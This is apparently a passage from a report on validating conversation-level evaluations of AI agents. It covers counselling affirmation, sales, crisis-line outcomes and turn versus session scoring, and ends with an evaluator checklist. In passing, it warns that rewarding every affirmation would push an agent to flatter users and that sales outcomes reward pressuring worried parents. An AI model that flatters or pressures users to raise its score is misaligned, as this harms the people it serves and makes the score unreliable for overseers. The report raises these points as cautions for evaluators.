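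These findings are correlational. Skilled counsellors may affirm more and also have better timing, and the timing could be what helps. Inaba tested the simplest alternative explanation, that counsellors praise clients who already feel better. Affirmation early in a session also went with a fall in distress, and counsellors were slightly more likely to affirm when the client's current distress was higher. These results make that explanation less plausible but don't prove that affirmation works.

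The effect is also small, since a correlation of −0.201 accounts for about 4% of the variation. A model was trained on these sessions to recognise good ones from the counsellor's mix of strategies, but its predictions had a correlation of only −0.072 with emotional change in a set of English conversations. In addition, a single language model labelled both the strategies and the distress, and the clients were acting. An evaluator could reasonably add a criterion for affirming something specific the client has done, but giving credit for every affirmation would encourage an agent to flatter people.

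### Sales and crisis lines

A purchase is a cruder outcome than distress, but it can be verified without interpreting a transcript. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers 60 conversations in which human agents sold a Chinese matchmaking service to parents of unmarried adults. The parents bought the service after 25 of these conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 graded every conversation on seven five-point scales.

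The average of the seven scales correlated with buying at 0.272. The scales for finding out what the parent needed (0.368) and for good pacing (0.354) had higher correlations, while the scale for remembering what the parent had said had almost none (0.018). Chen and colleagues conclude that averaging diluted the useful scales with useless ones. The idea is sensible, but with 60 conversations each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.25 either way, so the average may predict purchases as well as the best scale does. New weights raised the correlation to 0.351 on the same conversations used to choose them, so they may do less well on others.

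The result for memory is also ambiguous. It could mean that memory doesn't matter for sales, as Chen and colleagues think, or that nearly all the human agents remembered what parents told them, so conversations differed too little in memory for the scale to predict sales. In the second case, memory could still matter for an AI agent that forgets.

In their pilot of 14 conversations, higher scores went with fewer sales, largely because the pilot mixed human agents, whose conversations came from completed sales, with AI agents that sold nothing. A validity study should check that the link between scores and outcomes holds within each kind of agent.

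A purchase may also be the wrong outcome, since a salesperson can make a sale by pressuring a worried parent. For a health or crisis agent, the outcome has to be something good for the user.

Even a suitable outcome can be very noisy. *Adapting from Downturns* (Nguyen, Olson and colleagues, 2026) studied volunteer counsellors at Crisis Text Line, an American service that assigns people in distress to counsellors at random. A language model rated how well each conversation ended from 1 to 5, with low scores where the person left abruptly. The study split each counsellor's first 50 conversations into two sets of 25, and the average ratings of the two sets had a correlation of 0.45. Counsellors therefore differed consistently, but 25 conversations gave only a rough idea of how good each counsellor was.

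The averaging formula for raters implies that a single conversation would have a reliability of about 0.03, and that it would take 100 conversations per counsellor to reach 0.77. AI agents may differ from each other more than trained volunteers do, in which case fewer conversations would be enough. Still, a team that compares rubric scores with the outcomes of a few dozen conversations per agent could easily miss a real relationship.

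Nguyen and colleagues also use outcomes to locate bad turns. After every message, a model estimates the chance that the person will leave abruptly. The counsellor's reply followed by the largest rise in that estimate marks a *downturn*. A classifier used changes in how counsellors replied at these moments to distinguish those who later improved from those who didn't. It was right 59.2% of the time, compared with 55.7% for randomly chosen moments. That advantage is too small to show that the method finds the right turns. The method is still a promising way to check a turn rubric, because it uses outcomes to pick out turns without any rater having graded them.

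### Single replies, turns and sessions compared directly

The most useful validity study for choosing a scoring unit would score the same agents by single response, by turn and by session, then test which score best predicts an independent outcome. No published study appears to have done this, though a few have done part of it.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing whether a score measures dialogue quality. Three professional annotators held 50-turn conversations with each of five role-playing models, using eight characters, and rated the models on four qualities. The researchers then checked how often each automatic score ranked a pair of models in the same order as the annotators did, where guessing would give 0.50.

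| Quality | Whole session, with criteria | Whole session, without criteria | Single turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive ability | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Human-likeness | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Role consistency | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Contextual coherence | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The turn scores did worse on every quality. They mostly ranked the models in the wrong order for interactive ability, perhaps because an agent that ends every reply with a question seems engaging in a single turn but becomes tiresome over fifty. The turn version apparently had no detailed criteria either, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. The difference in coherence there is small.

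This is evidence for session scoring, but the test favours it. The annotators rated the models after whole conversations, so session scores, unlike turn scores, measured the same thing as the human ratings. The test also covered only five models, which give ten pairs to compare. The result shows that turn scores are a poor substitute for people's overall impressions of role-play, but not which score would better predict a patient's recovery or a student's exam result.

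In *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026), which evaluates agents that recommend products, the best automatic method's scores for the systems agreed with human ratings about equally well for turns (a correlation of 0.93) and whole dialogues (0.91). The study compared turn scores with human ratings of turns and dialogue scores with human ratings of dialogues, so it can't show that one unit is more valid than the other. It also warns that correlations between systems' average scores are less informative than correlations on individual conversations.

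In 2022, Smith and colleagues had crowdworkers judge chatbots either after every reply or at the end of a conversation with six messages from each side, to see which method detected differences between models most easily. Choosing between two replies at every turn worked best when the models differed in how well their replies fitted the conversation. Comparing whole conversations worked best when the difference emerged only over several turns, such as a habit of writing longer replies. Neither method was best overall. The study doesn't show whether the differences these methods detect matter to anyone.

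To compare the three scoring methods directly, researchers would randomly assign real users to several agents and measure an outcome outside the transcript, such as an unaided test a week later. Separate groups of experts would grade single replies, every turn and whole sessions, so that nobody's opinion of one unit affected their grading of another. Each group would have the same number of hours, since session scoring might otherwise look better only because raters spent longer on it. Tutoring is the natural place to start, because experts can already grade tutors' turns reliably and an exam is easier to arrange than a follow-up with people in crisis.

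### A checklist for reading someone else's evaluation

Few evaluators will have good answers to all of these questions. The first four matter for any comparison of agents, and the last four matter most when someone claims that a high score means users are better off.

1. What exactly did the raters grade, and what else could they see?
2. Could the user respond to what the agent said, or were the messages fixed?
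3. How well did experts agree on each criterion, on conversations they hadn't discussed? If a language model did the grading, how well did it agree with experts on the same unit?
4. How do the separate verdicts become one score, and could an agent rank highly despite a dangerous reply? Does the margin of error treat each session, not each turn, as one observation?
5. Did experts list what they would look for before seeing the rubric, so that its omissions would show?
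6. Do longer replies score higher, and does the ranking survive an adjustment for length?
7. Did experts also judge the conversations as a whole, without the rubric, and did the score follow their judgement?
8. Did anyone measure what happened to the users, and did they assign users to agents at random? Have developers trained the agent on the score since then?
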